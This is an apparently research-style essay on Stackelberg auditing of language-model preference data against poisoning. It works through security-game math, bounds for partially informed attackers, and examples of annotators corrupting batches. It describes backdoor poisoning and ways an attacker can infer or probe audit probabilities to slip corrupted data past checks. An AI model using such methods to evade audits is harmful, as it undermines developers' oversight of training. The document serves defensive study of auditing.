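# Guarantees Against Weaker and More Realistic Attackers in Stackelberg Auditing of Training Data

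## The audit game and the attacker it assumes

Stackelberg auditing is a way of checking data for tampering when the auditor can inspect only part of it. The auditor first commits to a probability of checking each part of the data. An attacker who has learned these probabilities then chooses what to corrupt. The method is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm commits first and a rival responds. Most of the mathematics comes from work on airport police and air marshals. Its use on language model training data was proposed in 2026.

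The data is mainly preference data. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful or safe. Developers then train it further on human judgements, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A paid annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such marks to predict which answer people would prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Much of the model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do, comes from the pattern of these marks rather than from written rules, so wrong marks can change how it behaves.

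Annotators often work through crowd-sourcing platforms, where the developer knows little about them and an outsider can sign up or pay someone who already has. Deliberately corrupting training data is called poisoning. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) sorts such attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse overall, a targeted attack makes it fail on one particular input, and a backdoor makes it misbehave whenever the attacker's chosen trigger appears. In preference data, a backdoor could be a set of comparisons in which the harmful answer wins whenever the prompt contains some odd phrase. The set need not be large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that, for ordinary training documents, 250 poisoned ones were enough whatever the size of the model.

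The auditor has to choose which preference judgements to check. Checking all of them would solve the problem, but few developers would pay for it. A preference judgement has no answer key, so someone the developer trusts has to read the prompt and both answers and judge again. A full check therefore amounts to collecting the data a second time with more expensive people. Honest annotators also disagree, so a single odd judgement is little evidence of dishonesty.

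### The security game

The standard model for such a choice is the security game. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain, Pita and colleagues, 2009) gave it the compact form that later work uses. In that paper, the targets are flights or airport terminals, and the resources are air marshals or dog patrols. For training data, each target is a batch of records that the auditor checks or the attacker corrupts as a unit, such as one annotator's output for a week. The auditor can check K of the n batches per round, where K < n. An audit policy is a list of coverage probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, each between 0 and 1, that add up to at most K.

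Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues prove that for any such list, some lottery over complete schedules of K checks produces exactly these probabilities. The auditor therefore needs to find only one probability per target, rather than one per schedule. With 100 targets and 10 checks, that is 100 probabilities instead of about 1.7 × 10¹³.

Each batch i carries four payoffs. Two belong to the auditor, dᵢ(checked) and dᵢ(unchecked), and two to the attacker, aᵢ(checked) and aᵢ(unchecked). If the attacker goes for batch i, the expected payoffs are:

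- for the auditor, pᵢ × dᵢ(checked) + (1 − pᵢ) × dᵢ(unchecked)
- for the attacker, pᵢ × aᵢ(checked) + (1 − pᵢ) × aᵢ(unchecked)

Checking the attacked batch helps the auditor and hurts the attacker. The game also assumes that checking any other batch affects neither side. This assumption makes the game easy to solve, but it is doubtful for training data, where the damage from one poisoned batch may depend on what other poisoned data the audit missed.

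The attacker's best response to a policy is the batch with the highest expected payoff for the attacker. The Stackelberg policy maximises the auditor's expected payoff, assuming the attacker best-responds and settles any tie in the auditor's favour. The minimax policy minimises the largest expected harm that any attacker action could cause. In a zero-sum game, where the attacker's gain always equals the auditor's loss, the two policies are the same, and they match what the auditor would play if both sides moved at once. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, use "minimax" for the policy that minimises the attacker's best payoff. This is also the same policy in a zero-sum game, but it may differ in other games.

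It may seem odd that an auditor should bind itself and let the attacker find out. Binding itself to a fixed schedule would indeed be a gift to the attacker. A lottery is different, because the attacker learns the odds and not the draw. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which commitment pays. The leader chooses between a and b, the follower between c and d:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
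|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | leader 1, follower 1 | leader 3, follower 0 |
| Leader plays b | leader 0, follower 0 | leader 2, follower 1 |

The leader gets one more from a than from b, whatever the follower does. If both move at once, the leader plays a, the follower answers with c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin toss between a and b, the follower expects 0.5 from either c or d, and if the follower picks d, the leader gets 2.5 on average.

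The leader gets 2.5 only if the follower, who is indifferent between c and d, chooses d. The usual defence of assuming this is that the leader can make the follower strictly prefer d by giving up very little. If the leader plays a with probability 0.49, the follower expects 0.51 from d and 0.49 from c, and the leader still gets 2.49. The follower's 0.02 preference for d acts as a safety margin, and a margin this small is enough if the follower never errs.

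The auditor is the leader in this game because it first fixes the audit probabilities. The attacker, knowing them, then corrupts a batch and submits it, and only afterward does the auditor draw lots and check. The corrupted data therefore arrives before anyone checks it, which Anthropic regards as an advantage for defenders because they can recheck both the dataset and the trained model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. Other poisoning papers often make the attacker the leader and the party that trains the model the follower, as Lu and colleagues do, though they regard either order as realistic.

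### Three batches and one audit

Suppose three batches of training data would do harm of 10, 6 and 3 if corrupted and unchecked (the numbers are invented for illustration). Checking a corrupted batch removes all its harm. In each round, the auditor can check one batch and the attacker corrupts one. The game is zero-sum.

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues solve games of this kind with ORIGAMI, a procedure simple enough to do by hand. It starts with the most harmful batch and gives it just enough coverage to make it no more attractive than the next one. Covering batch 1 with probability 0.4 lowers its expected harm from 10 to 6, level with batch 2. Lowering both to 3, the level of batch 3, would take 0.7 on batch 1 and 0.5 on batch 2, which is 1.2 audits, and there is only one. So batch 3 stays uncovered, and the remaining 0.6 goes to the first two batches in the proportion that keeps them level,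 with 0.225 more for batch 1 and 0.375 for batch 2. The result is p = (0.625, 0.375, 0).

The same answer follows from a single equation. Expected harm on each of the first two batches is (1 − p) times the harm of the batch, and setting 10 × (1 − p₁) equal to 6 × (1 − p₂), with p₁ + p₂ = 1, gives p₁ = 0.625 and an expected harm of 3.75 on either. Batch 3 offers the attacker only 3. A uniqueness theorem in Korzhyk and colleagues applies here, so no other policy does as well. Some natural alternatives do clearly worse:

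| Audit policy | Harm if batch 1 attacked | Harm if batch 2 attacked | Harm if batch 3 attacked | Harm from a strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit batch 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Uniform, 1/3 each | 6.67 | 4 | 2 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to harm | 4.74 | 4.11 | 2.53 | 4.74 |
| Minimax (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 3.75 |

Uniform auditing performs worst because it spends a third of the effort on a batch that a strong attacker would never target.

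The figure of 3.75 holds only if the draw stays secret. If the attacker learns each round which batch the auditor is about to check, the harm is 6 when the draw falls on batch 1 and 10 when it falls on batch 2, or 7.5 on average. An auditor who cannot keep the draw secret would do better to check batch 1 every time, which limits the harm to 6.

### The proposal of 2026

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies this game to training data. Milind Tambe, who co-wrote both of the security-game papers above, is also a co-author of this one. The paper is a research proposal without theorems or experiments, and it appeared in the "blue sky ideas" track of AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. It recommends using security games to audit a language model's training data, evaluate the model before release, and decide which model to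 deploy on which task.

The training-data part describes a feedback-auditing game. An attacker chooses which data to corrupt to pull the model as far as possible from the norms its developer has set out in a document such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. An auditor with limited resources commits to a policy beforehand. Kim and colleagues contrast this with current filters, which sort records into good and bad by a fixed rule and so let an attacker craft records that fall just below the threshold. An audit might involve discarding or relabeling suspect records, comparing annotators, or inspecting the records that most influence the model. Weaker language models could do some of this work, though Kim and colleagues suspect that they would miss subtle corruption. They insist on randomizing because an attacker can exploit a fixed pattern if even a little information leaks.

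In the preprint, the attacker "must act first", a remark missing from the conference version. This refers to handing in the data, and the policy still comes before the attack in both versions.

Kim and colleagues describe several obstacles, the hardest of which is estimating the payoffs. At an airport, experts can at least estimate the loss from an attack on a given terminal. For a batch of preference marks, the auditor would need to estimate how much worse the trained model would behave because of that batch, using noisy data that changes over time and possibly comes from colluding annotators. If the estimates are wrong, the guarantee can fail. In the three-batch example, if batch 3 actually does harm 8 instead of 3, the minimax policy still leaves it unaudited and the expected harm is 8, more than double the guaranteed 3.75. Kim and colleagues also ask how to run randomized audits that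 attackers can partly observe. Finally, they note that security games assume "a very strong adversary" and call for research into what guarantees hold against weaker or more realistic ones.

As of early October 2026, there was no known follow-up by these authors and no known theorem by anyone else on audit policies for training data. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) mentions recent work that applies Stackelberg auditing models to AI oversight, but the nearest results each lack some part of the game. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) has a similar form, in which a principal commits to a probability of auditing each report from several agents, but it treats audit games in general and does not model how a corrupted record affects training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves how best to allocate a limited number of trusted labels during training. In that paper,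 the model itself cheats by exploiting a weak automatic grader, and the theorem concerns a frozen state of the model, so nobody responds to the audit policy.

The other results involve poisoning but not the choice of which batches to audit. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who each weigh their costs and decide whether to act at all. *MEMSAD* (2026) proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when a defender sets a detection threshold for poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) deals with training data itself, and shows that the best achievable extra error grows as √(dη), where η is the fraction of examples the attacker can corrupt and d measures how rich the class of candidate rules is. That guarantee applies to the learning algorithm,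 and the setting has no auditor. Anyone who wants guarantees for the audit game has to adapt them from security games in other fields and check at each step whether the assumptions still hold.

### What "strong" takes for granted

"Strong" bundles together several assumptions that can fail separately.

One assumption is that the strong attacker knows the exact audit policy. It knows that batch 1 is checked with probability 0.625, not just that it is checked often. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody sees an audit policy in full, but argue that annotators can still learn a good deal about which samples and people tend to be audited.

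Assuming that the attacker makes no mistakes is separate from assuming that it knows every probability. An attacker may know the probabilities and still choose badly, out of haste or because it misjudges what a batch is worth. The strong attacker always takes the batch that offers it more, even when the choice is between 3.75 and 3.74, and a Stackelberg policy may depend on this.

The standard game is not pessimistic about the attacker's means, because it lets the attacker corrupt only one batch. If the attacker in the example can corrupt two, then under p = (0.625, 0.375, 0) it corrupts the first two batches and causes an expected harm of 7.5. The policy (0.7, 0.3, 0) would reduce that to 7.2, so the best policy against one corrupted batch is no longer the best against two.

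What the attacker knows about the checks hardly matters in the standard game, because a check there always works. Real checks miss things, and an attacker who knows how a check operates can exploit what it misses. *SAGE* (2026) assumes that the attacker lacks some of this knowledge. It cleans poisoned data by comparing each training example with a small set of examples that someone has already inspected. The inspection usually happens after the poisoning, so the attacker cannot know which examples will be in the set. The paper explicitly makes no claim against an attacker who does know.

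Finally, the strong attacker faces no penalty for getting caught beyond what the payoffs record, and the game requires it to attack something. In the three-batch example, a caught attacker gets zero, the same as if it had not attacked, so it has no reason to hold back. A paid annotator does have a reason, because getting caught could mean losing an account and a month's wages.

### The conservative-principle argument

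Kim and colleagues defend the strong attacker as a "conservative design principle". They argue that a policy that works against an attacker who has learned part of it will probably also work in milder conditions. It seems natural that an attacker with less knowledge or skill would do no more damage.

In a zero-sum game like the example, the minimax policy keeps expected harm at or below 3.75 against any attacker limited to one batch, however it chooses, as long as its choice does not depend on the draw. Such an attacker hits the three batches with some probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. The expected harm is then q₁ × 3.75 + q₂ × 3.75 + q₃ × 3, a weighted average that cannot exceed 3.75. This argument can fail outside zero-sum games, because the auditor may have chosen a policy that makes a clever attacker prefer a batch where it does little damage, and a clumsy attacker may choose a more harmful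 one.

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the Stackelberg policy is still an equilibrium policy when the attacker cannot see it, whether or not the game is zero-sum. The result requires that an auditor who can check a set of batches together can also check any subset of it. Auditing batches one at a time meets this condition. The auditor then doesn't need to know whether the attacker sees the policy, as long as an attacker who doesn't see it plays its side of the equilibrium.

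The result no longer holds when the attacker can hit several targets at once. In one example, an attack on the first of three targets would badly hurt the defender, but guarding that target does little to limit the harm once an attack comes. If the attacker can observe the coverage and attacks two targets at once, the defender should cover the first target with probability 2/3, solely to deter an attack on it. An attacker who cannot observe the coverage is not deterred by it, so the defender should then leave the first target uncovered and split the effort evenly between the other two. Poisoners who run many accounts seem closer to this multiple-attack case than to the single attack of the standard game. I would therefore treat the conservative principle as a theorem for zero-sum games with one attacked batch, and as a reasonable guess elsewhere.

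### Three things a guarantee can promise

The results on weaker attackers do not all promise the same thing, and it is easy to take one promise for another.

Some guarantees cap the expected harm. Whatever a one-batch attacker does, the expected harm per round is at most 3.75. In any single round, however, a corrupted batch 1 still gets through with probability 0.375 and does its full harm of 10.

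Other results bound how much extra harm the auditor allows by planning for the wrong attacker. Suppose the attacker picks one of the three batches blindly. The minimax policy then allows an expected harm of 3.5, while always auditing batch 1 would allow only 3, so planning for a strong attacker adds 0.5. The opposite mistake adds 2.25, because an auditor who expects blind attacks and always audits batch 1 suffers a harm of 6 against a strong attacker, when 3.75 was possible. In this example, the difference between the two increases is a better argument for caution than the cap alone. A bound on the extra harm can also be small when the total harm is large, if no policy would have reduced the harm much.

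The remaining kind of result gives a condition under which an attacker expects no net gain from cheating. It requires an attacker who has something to lose, so the example is no longer zero-sum. Suppose an annotator gains the harm figure h by corrupting a batch unnoticed and loses a penalty F if caught. The annotator expects no net gain when (1 − p) × h is at most p × F. Under the minimax policy, a penalty of 6 is enough to protect batch 1, and batch 2 needs a penalty of 10. The policy never checks batch 3, so no penalty can protect it, and an annotator who cheats only when they expect to gain will cheat there.

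## An attacker who has seen only some of the audits

No auditor would publish its exact audit probabilities, so a real attacker has to estimate them by watching. Suppose the attacker has watched k rounds and seen every check. It uses the observed frequencies as its estimates, so if 7 out of 10 rounds included a check of batch 1, it estimates that batch's audit probability as 0.7. It then corrupts whichever batch looks most profitable.

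Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, analyse this attacker in zero-sum games. The auditor can keep the minimax policy, as if the attacker knew everything, or tailor the policy to an attacker with exactly k observations. A tailored policy exploits the attacker's sampling errors, but the auditor needs to know k to compute it. Blum and colleagues prove that a "lazy" auditor, who keeps the minimax policy, loses little by doing so once k is large.

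### Why the cap holds whatever the attacker believes

In the three-batch example (harms of 10, 6 and 3, one check per round), the minimax policy caps the expected harm at 3.75, because no batch offers the attacker more than that. Blum and colleagues build the cap into a lemma that ranks three payoffs to the auditor:

- the tailored policy against an attacker with k observations earns at least as much as
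- the minimax policy against the same attacker, which earns at least as much as
- the minimax policy against a strong attacker.

The upper inequality holds because the tailored policy is by definition the best one against that attacker. The lower inequality is the cap. Its proof does not depend on how the attacker forms its beliefs, so it holds for an attacker who has seen two rounds, heard a false rumour, or guessed.

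Sometimes the auditor does better than the cap without trying to. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) gives a zero-sum game in which the leader's minimax policy is a fair coin toss that guarantees 0.5. If the follower has seen only one toss, that toss misleads it half the time into a response that gives the leader 1, so the leader averages 0.75. The gain over 0.5 shrinks exponentially as the follower sees more tosses, and after 100 it is below 0.004.

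The cap requires each round's draw to be independent of the earlier ones, and an auditor can break this condition by accident. Suppose the auditor in the three-batch example thinks it wasteful to check batch 2 twice in a row, so it always checks batch 1 after batch 2. After checking batch 1, it checks batch 2 with probability 0.6. In the long run, batch 1 still gets 62.5% of the checks and batch 2 gets 37.5%. But an attacker who knows this pattern and saw only the last round can cause an expected harm of 6 every round by corrupting whichever batch the auditor just checked. Batch 2 is then certain to escape, and batch 1 escapes with probability 0.6.

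### How much tailoring can gain

The cap says nothing about how much better a tailored policy might do. For this, Blum and colleagues scale all payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. The auditor has m resources, each of which can check up to d batches per round. Their theorem, with the constants from the proof, is that against an attacker with k observations the tailored policy beats the minimax policy by at most

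2 × √(ln(mdk + 1) / k) + 2 / (mdk + 1).

The proof compares both policies with v, the payoff that the minimax policy guarantees. The lemma already shows that the minimax policy earns at least v against this attacker. The remaining step is to show that the tailored policy cannot earn much more than v.

Suppose the true coverage of the batch the attacker chooses is at most ε higher than the attacker estimates from the k rounds it observed. The observed frequencies are themselves a possible audit policy, since the auditor could replay one of those rounds at random. The attacker best-responds to that policy, and no policy earns the auditor more than v against a best response. Because payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the extra coverage adds at most 2ε to the auditor's payoff, so the auditor earns at most v + 2ε.

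The attacker's estimates need to be good for only a limited number of batches. In k rounds it can see at most mdk different batches checked. If all batches are ranked by what the attacker would gain from them if nobody checked, then at least one of the top mdk + 1 was never checked in the attacker's sample, and the attacker likes it at least as much as any lower-ranked batch. The attack therefore falls within the top mdk + 1, which is why the total number of batches does not appear in the bound.

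Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its mean. It implies that, for any one batch, the observed frequency falls short of the true coverage by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2ε²k). By a union bound over the mdk + 1 batches that matter, the chance that any estimate is this bad is at most (mdk + 1) × e^(−2ε²k). Blum and colleagues choose ε = √(ln(mdk + 1) / k), which reduces this bound to 1/(mdk + 1). If any estimate is this bad, the auditor gains at most 2, the whole range of payoffs. Adding 2ε and 2/(mdk + 1) gives the theorem.

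With d = 1, the bound comes to:

| Rounds observed (k) | One check per round | 1,000 checks per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The theorem's bound depends heavily on the number of observed rounds, k, but only logarithmically on the number of checks. In the three-batch example, where harm runs from 0 to 10, one unit of payoff is 5 units of harm. At k = 100, the theorem therefore allows tailoring to save up to 2.25 out of 3.75 units of harm, which is too much to justify "almost optimal". At k = 10,000, it allows a saving of at most 0.30.

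If the auditor can only approximate the minimax policy, and the approximate policy's guarantee falls short of v by α, the theorem still holds with its bound increased by α. This matters when each resource checks several batches at once, because finding the exact policy can then be computationally intractable.

The bound limits the difference between payoffs, not their ratio. In one of the paper's examples, the auditor has a single check to protect n batches, and gets 1 for catching the attack and −1/(n − 1) for missing it. The minimax policy earns 0. With 100 batches and an attacker who has seen nine rounds, the auditor can spread the check evenly over ten batches. At least one of those ten has not been checked in nine rounds, so the attacker picks one of them, and the auditor earns about 0.09. The difference between the two payoffs is small, but their ratio is infinite.

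### Games in which tailoring pays

Blum and colleagues also prove two lower bounds, by building games in which the minimax policy really does forgo something.

For any m, d and k, there is a game in which the gain from tailoring is of order 1/√k. Half the batches are valuable and half are nearly worthless, and the minimax policy covers each batch with probability 0.5. The tailored policy covers each valuable batch with probability 0.5 + 1/√(4(k + 1)), or about 0.55 at k = 100. An attacker usually notices this and attacks a nearly worthless batch. In about 16% of cases, its sample leads it to underestimate the coverage of a valuable batch and attack that batch instead. The resulting gain is about 0.16/√(k + 1), or 0.016 at k = 100. The upper bound for one check per round was 0.45, so the two bounds shrink with k at the same rate, apart from a logarithm, but differ widely in size.

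The other lower bound is more worrying for data audits. If 2md is at least "2k choose k", the number of ways to pick k things out of 2k, then there is a game in which tailoring gains almost 1/2. With one check per round, the result applies only at k = 1. But an auditor of training data may make many checks per round. With m = 1,000 and d = 1, 2md is 2,000, which lies between "12 choose 6" (924) and "14 choose 7" (3,432), so the result applies up to k = 6.

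The construction for k = 6 has 100,000 batches, and the auditor gets 1 for catching an attack and 0 for missing it. The minimax policy spreads its 1,000 checks evenly, so it covers each batch with probability 0.01 and earns 0.01. The tailored policy ignores all but 924 batches and draws one of 12 schedules at random, each covering half of the 924. Each of these batches appears in exactly six schedules, and no six schedules together cover them all, so after six rounds the attacker always finds at least one of the 924 that it has never seen checked. It attacks that batch, which the auditor covers half the time, so the auditor earns 0.5.

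An attacker who has seen six rounds has also never seen a check on any of the other 99,076 batches, which really are unprotected. It attacks one of the 924 only because Blum and colleagues have it break ties in favour of batches earlier in the list. Making those 924 slightly more valuable would have the same effect. An attacker who picked at random among the batches it had never seen checked would almost always pick an unprotected one, and the auditor would earn close to nothing.

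In both constructions, the gap is a gain that the auditor forgoes by keeping the minimax policy. The cap still holds, and the auditor still gets the guaranteed value in each game, though in the game with 100,000 batches this was only 0.01. When the auditor checks such a small share of the batches, the cap is worth so little that the auditor has almost nothing to lose by trying a tailored policy.

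### One, two and three observed rounds

The three-batch example is small enough to work out exactly. An attacker who has seen one round believes that the auditor always checks the batch it saw checked. If that was batch 1, it attacks batch 2, and otherwise it attacks batch 1. An auditor who checks only the first two batches, with probabilities p₁ and 1 − p₁, then faces an expected harm of

6 × p₁² + 10 × (1 − p₁)².

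This is smallest at p₁ = 0.625, the minimax policy, where it equals 3.75. Using some checks on batch 3 increases it. So at k = 1, tailoring the policy to this attacker gains nothing, even though the attacker knows almost as little as it could.

At k = 2, the attacker may see batch 1 checked twice, in which case it attacks batch 2. If it sees each of the first two batches checked once, it believes that both have coverage of 0.5. Batch 1 then looks worth 5 and batch 2 only 3, so it attacks batch 1, as it also does after seeing batch 2 checked twice. The expected harm becomes

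6 × p₁³ + 10 × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₁²).

Among policies that audit only the first two batches, the best one has p₁ of about 0.71 and brings the expected harm down to 3.59. The auditor exploits the split sample, after which the attacker goes for batch 1, by covering batch 1 more heavily. The saving of 0.16 depends on the attacker having seen exactly two rounds:

| Audit policy | Attacker saw 1 round | Attacker saw 2 rounds | Attacker saw 3 rounds | Attacker knows the policy |
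|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Tailored to 2 rounds (0.71, 0.29, 0) | 3.87 | 3.59 | 3.98 | 4.26 |

If the attacker has seen one round more or fewer than the auditor assumed, the saving becomes a loss. If the auditor knew that the attacker had seen three rounds, the best policy would lower p₁ to about 0.60 instead of raising it, and would save only 0.01. Few auditors could estimate k this accurately, and those who could would have to recalculate the policy as the attacker saw more rounds.

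### Models that do tailor the policy

Earlier work on security games took the opposite approach and computed policies for an attacker with limited observations. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the auditor knows how many rounds the attacker will observe and what the attacker believed beforehand. The attacker is Bayesian, so it combines this prior belief with what it sees. With one check per round and the weakest prior in the paper's worked examples, the attacker adds one imaginary check of every batch to the real checks it has counted. After seeing two rounds in a game with three batches, it therefore never estimates any batch's coverage as 0 or 1.

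More observation can make such an attacker worse off. In one of their examples, two batches do harm of 1 and 0.99. The lowest expected harm the auditor can achieve is 0.497 if the attacker sees one round and 0.469 if it sees two. As in the three-batch example, the attacker goes for the slightly more valuable batch after a split sample, and the auditor can prepare by giving that batch extra coverage.

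The set of batches worth protecting also changes erratically with the number of rounds the attacker has seen. With harms of 1.3, 1.3 and 1, the best policy checks the third batch about 16% of the time if the attacker has seen two rounds, and never if it has seen three. In another example, the best policy never checks one of four batches. The attacker targets that batch only if it sees each of the other three checked exactly three times in nine rounds, which happens about 9% of the time. An and colleagues warn that policies built on such details could backfire if the auditor misjudges the number of observations even slightly.

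Their experiments nevertheless show large gains from tailoring. They drew 100 random games with five targets, one check, and payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker had seen one round, the Stackelberg policy earned 49.3 less than the policy tailored to that attacker. After ten rounds, the difference was still 26.2. A defender who tailored to the wrong number of rounds usually lost less than one who did not tailor at all. Planning for ten rounds when the attacker had seen one earned 21.3 less than the correctly tailored policy. But when the attacker had seen ten rounds, a defender who planned for one earned 41.0 less, a larger loss than the Stackelberg policy's 26.2. An auditor who tailors should therefore guess high when unsure how many rounds the attacker has seen. An and colleagues also report significant gains on data from Los Angeles airport, with eight terminals and one dog unit.

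Blum and colleagues point out that these numbers do not contradict the theorem, because the random games are not zero-sum and the theorem fails without that condition. The gains are also large because of the prior, which is equivalent to 55 imaginary observations spread evenly over the five targets. After ten real rounds, the prior still makes up about 85% of the attacker's belief. A defender who knows this can plan for an attacker who treats all targets as almost equally protected. An attacker who learned faster would be harder to exploit. In a separate test on zero-sum games, the tailored policy moved towards the Stackelberg policy as the number of observations grew.

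A fixed number of observations is a strange assumption, since an attacker can decide whether to continue based on what it has seen. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) lets the attacker make that choice and subtracts a surveillance cost λ from its payoff for each further round. The paper proves that the attacker always stops eventually. Each new round shifts its belief less than the one before, so the possible gain from observing again keeps falling while λ stays the same. If M is the largest difference that a check can make to the attacker's payoff, the gain from one more round falls below λ once the number of observed rounds exceeds M/λ, minus an adjustment for the prior. In the three-batch example, with M = 10, λ = 0.1 and a weak prior, the attacker would stop after at most 97 rounds.

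In 20 random non-zero-sum games, the policy computed for this attacker did better than the 2012 method, which did better than the Stackelberg policy, at every observation cost between 0.2 and 0.6. The order stayed the same when the defender overestimated the attacker's observation cost by up to 0.2 and so expected it to watch for less time than it did. The experiments did not include underestimates, because low costs make the attacker's decision problem very slow to solve. All these comparisons tested the policy against the kind of attacker it was designed for, with no human participants, so they measure the defender's gain only if the model of the attacker is right.

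*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) includes experiments with human participants. Its algorithm, COBRA, is based on a psychological finding called anchoring. People who know nothing about a set of events tend to consider them equally likely, and they are slow to revise this belief as evidence comes in. COBRA assumes that the attacker's belief is a mixture, with weight α on a uniform policy and weight 1 − α on the true one, so α ranges from 1 for an attacker who has seen nothing to 0 for one who knows the policy. COBRA also guards against attackers who settle for a nearly optimal choice, but in a zero-sum game this precaution alone produces the minimax policy.

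In the main experiment, 178 engineering students each tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors while three pirates stood guard. Before choosing, they had seen the pirates' positions in 0, 5 or 20 rounds, or had read the exact probabilities for each door. Each point won or lost was worth 15 cents, and 40 students played each version of the game. One of the four payoff tables was zero-sum, and its results are the closest thing to a human test of the theorem:

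| What the student had seen | α used by COBRA | COBRA compared with the minimax policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Better, but not statistically significant |
| 5 rounds | 0.75 | Significantly better |
| 20 rounds | 0.25 | Same policy |
| Exact probabilities | 0 | Same policy |

Pita and colleagues also tried keeping α at 0.75 throughout. Against students who had seen 20 rounds or the exact probabilities, that policy did worse than minimax. Tailoring therefore helped when the attacker had seen little and the auditor knew it, but hurt when the auditor underestimated what the attacker had seen. The gains were larger in non-zero-sum games. In one of them, where students saw the exact probabilities, the pirates lost an average of 0.33 points per game with a constant-α version of COBRA and 2.19 with the Stackelberg policy. Part of that difference comes from COBRA's precaution against students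 making nearly best choices.

Anchoring can make the benefit of tailoring far larger than the theorem's upper bound, which covers only attackers who believe the frequencies they observe. Suppose that the attacker in the three-batch example has α = 0.75 and that the auditor always checks batch 1. The attacker estimates the coverage of batch 1 at 0.5 and that of each other batch at 0.25. Batch 1 then looks worth 5 and batch 2 looks worth 4.5, so the attacker corrupts batch 1 and causes no harm. But if α is really 0.65, batch 2 looks better, and the harm is 6. The benefit therefore depends on the value of α, which Pita and colleagues set partly by trial runs and partly by choosing arbitrary values. The minimax policy limits the expected harm to 3.75 for every value of α.

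### What an annotator can see

The unit in all these models is the round, which may be long for an annotator. If the auditor draws once a week, 100 observed rounds take almost two years, and 10,000 take 192 years. An annotator who has worked for half a year has seen 26 rounds. With 1,000 checks per round, the theorem then limits the gain from tailoring only to about 1.25 out of a possible 2. The near-optimality of the minimax policy therefore helps little in practice against most annotators, but the cap applies from the first week.

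An annotator also sees much less of each round than the attacker in the models does. The partial leaks that Kim and colleagues expect would reach an annotator mainly through the annotator's own work. An item may come back with a correction, a payment may fail to arrive, or a warning may appear on the account. The annotator would not learn about checks of other people's batches unless those people mentioned them. In both papers by An and colleagues, the attacker sees every target in each round, and both papers leave an attacker who watches only some targets to future work. No bound on the gain from tailoring is known for that case either, but the cap still holds because it does not depend on what the attacker has seen.

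An annotator may see no sign of a check that finds nothing wrong, so an honest annotator whose work always passes might conclude that nobody checks it, even if someone checks half of it. To learn more, an attacker would have to plant harmless mistakes and wait to see which ones come back. Each planted mistake puts the attacker's account at risk, a risk that plays much the same role as the observation cost in the 2013 model. The auditor can make the audit probabilities harder to infer by delaying feedback, or by returning items for review at random whether or not anyone has checked them.

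Attackers with many accounts are best placed to learn the policy, because they can pool the feedback each account receives. If they corrupt several batches in the same round, the cap of 3.75 does not apply to them, no matter how few audits they have seen.

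## An attacker whose aim differs from the auditor's loss

The cap of 3.75 depends on the game being zero-sum, and the attacker that Kim and colleagues describe nearly fits this assumption. But suppose a company pays an annotator to make the model recommend its products. The company wants sales, so the batches it most wants to corrupt may not be the ones where corruption does the most harm. Against such an attacker, the Stackelberg policy can leave the auditor worse off when the attacker makes mistakes.

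### Three batches with different stakes

The following table keeps the attacker's gains from the earlier example and changes only the auditor's harms. The numbers and topics are again invented for illustration.

| Batch | Attacker's gain if unchecked | Auditor's harm if unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 1: shopping questions | 10 | 4 |
| 2: medical questions | 6 | 12 |
| 3: travel questions | 3 | 3 |

A check still removes both the gain and the harm, and the auditor can still check one batch per round. The auditor would much rather the attacker corrupted shopping than medicine, so the Stackelberg policy checks batch 1 as often as it can without driving the attacker to batch 2. The limit is where 10 × (1 − p₁) equals 6 × (1 − p₂), which gives p = (0.625, 0.375, 0), the same policy as before. The attacker's expected gain is 3.75 from either of the first two batches. If it breaks the tie in the auditor's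 favour, it corrupts batch 1, and the expected harm is 4 × 0.375 = 1.5.

The attacker's payoffs give it no reason to break the tie that way. If it picks batch 2 instead, it gains just as much, and the expected harm is 12 × 0.625 = 7.5, five times the promised 1.5. An attacker who estimates the audit probabilities from what it has seen will often pick batch 2. After many rounds, its estimate of p₁ is very close to 0.625 but about equally likely to be too high or too low. Batch 2 looks better when the estimate is too high, so the expected harm settles at about 4.5, halfway between 1.5 and 7.5. An attacker who picks one of the three batches at random does less harm, 4 on average, and the strong attacker does the least, 1.5.

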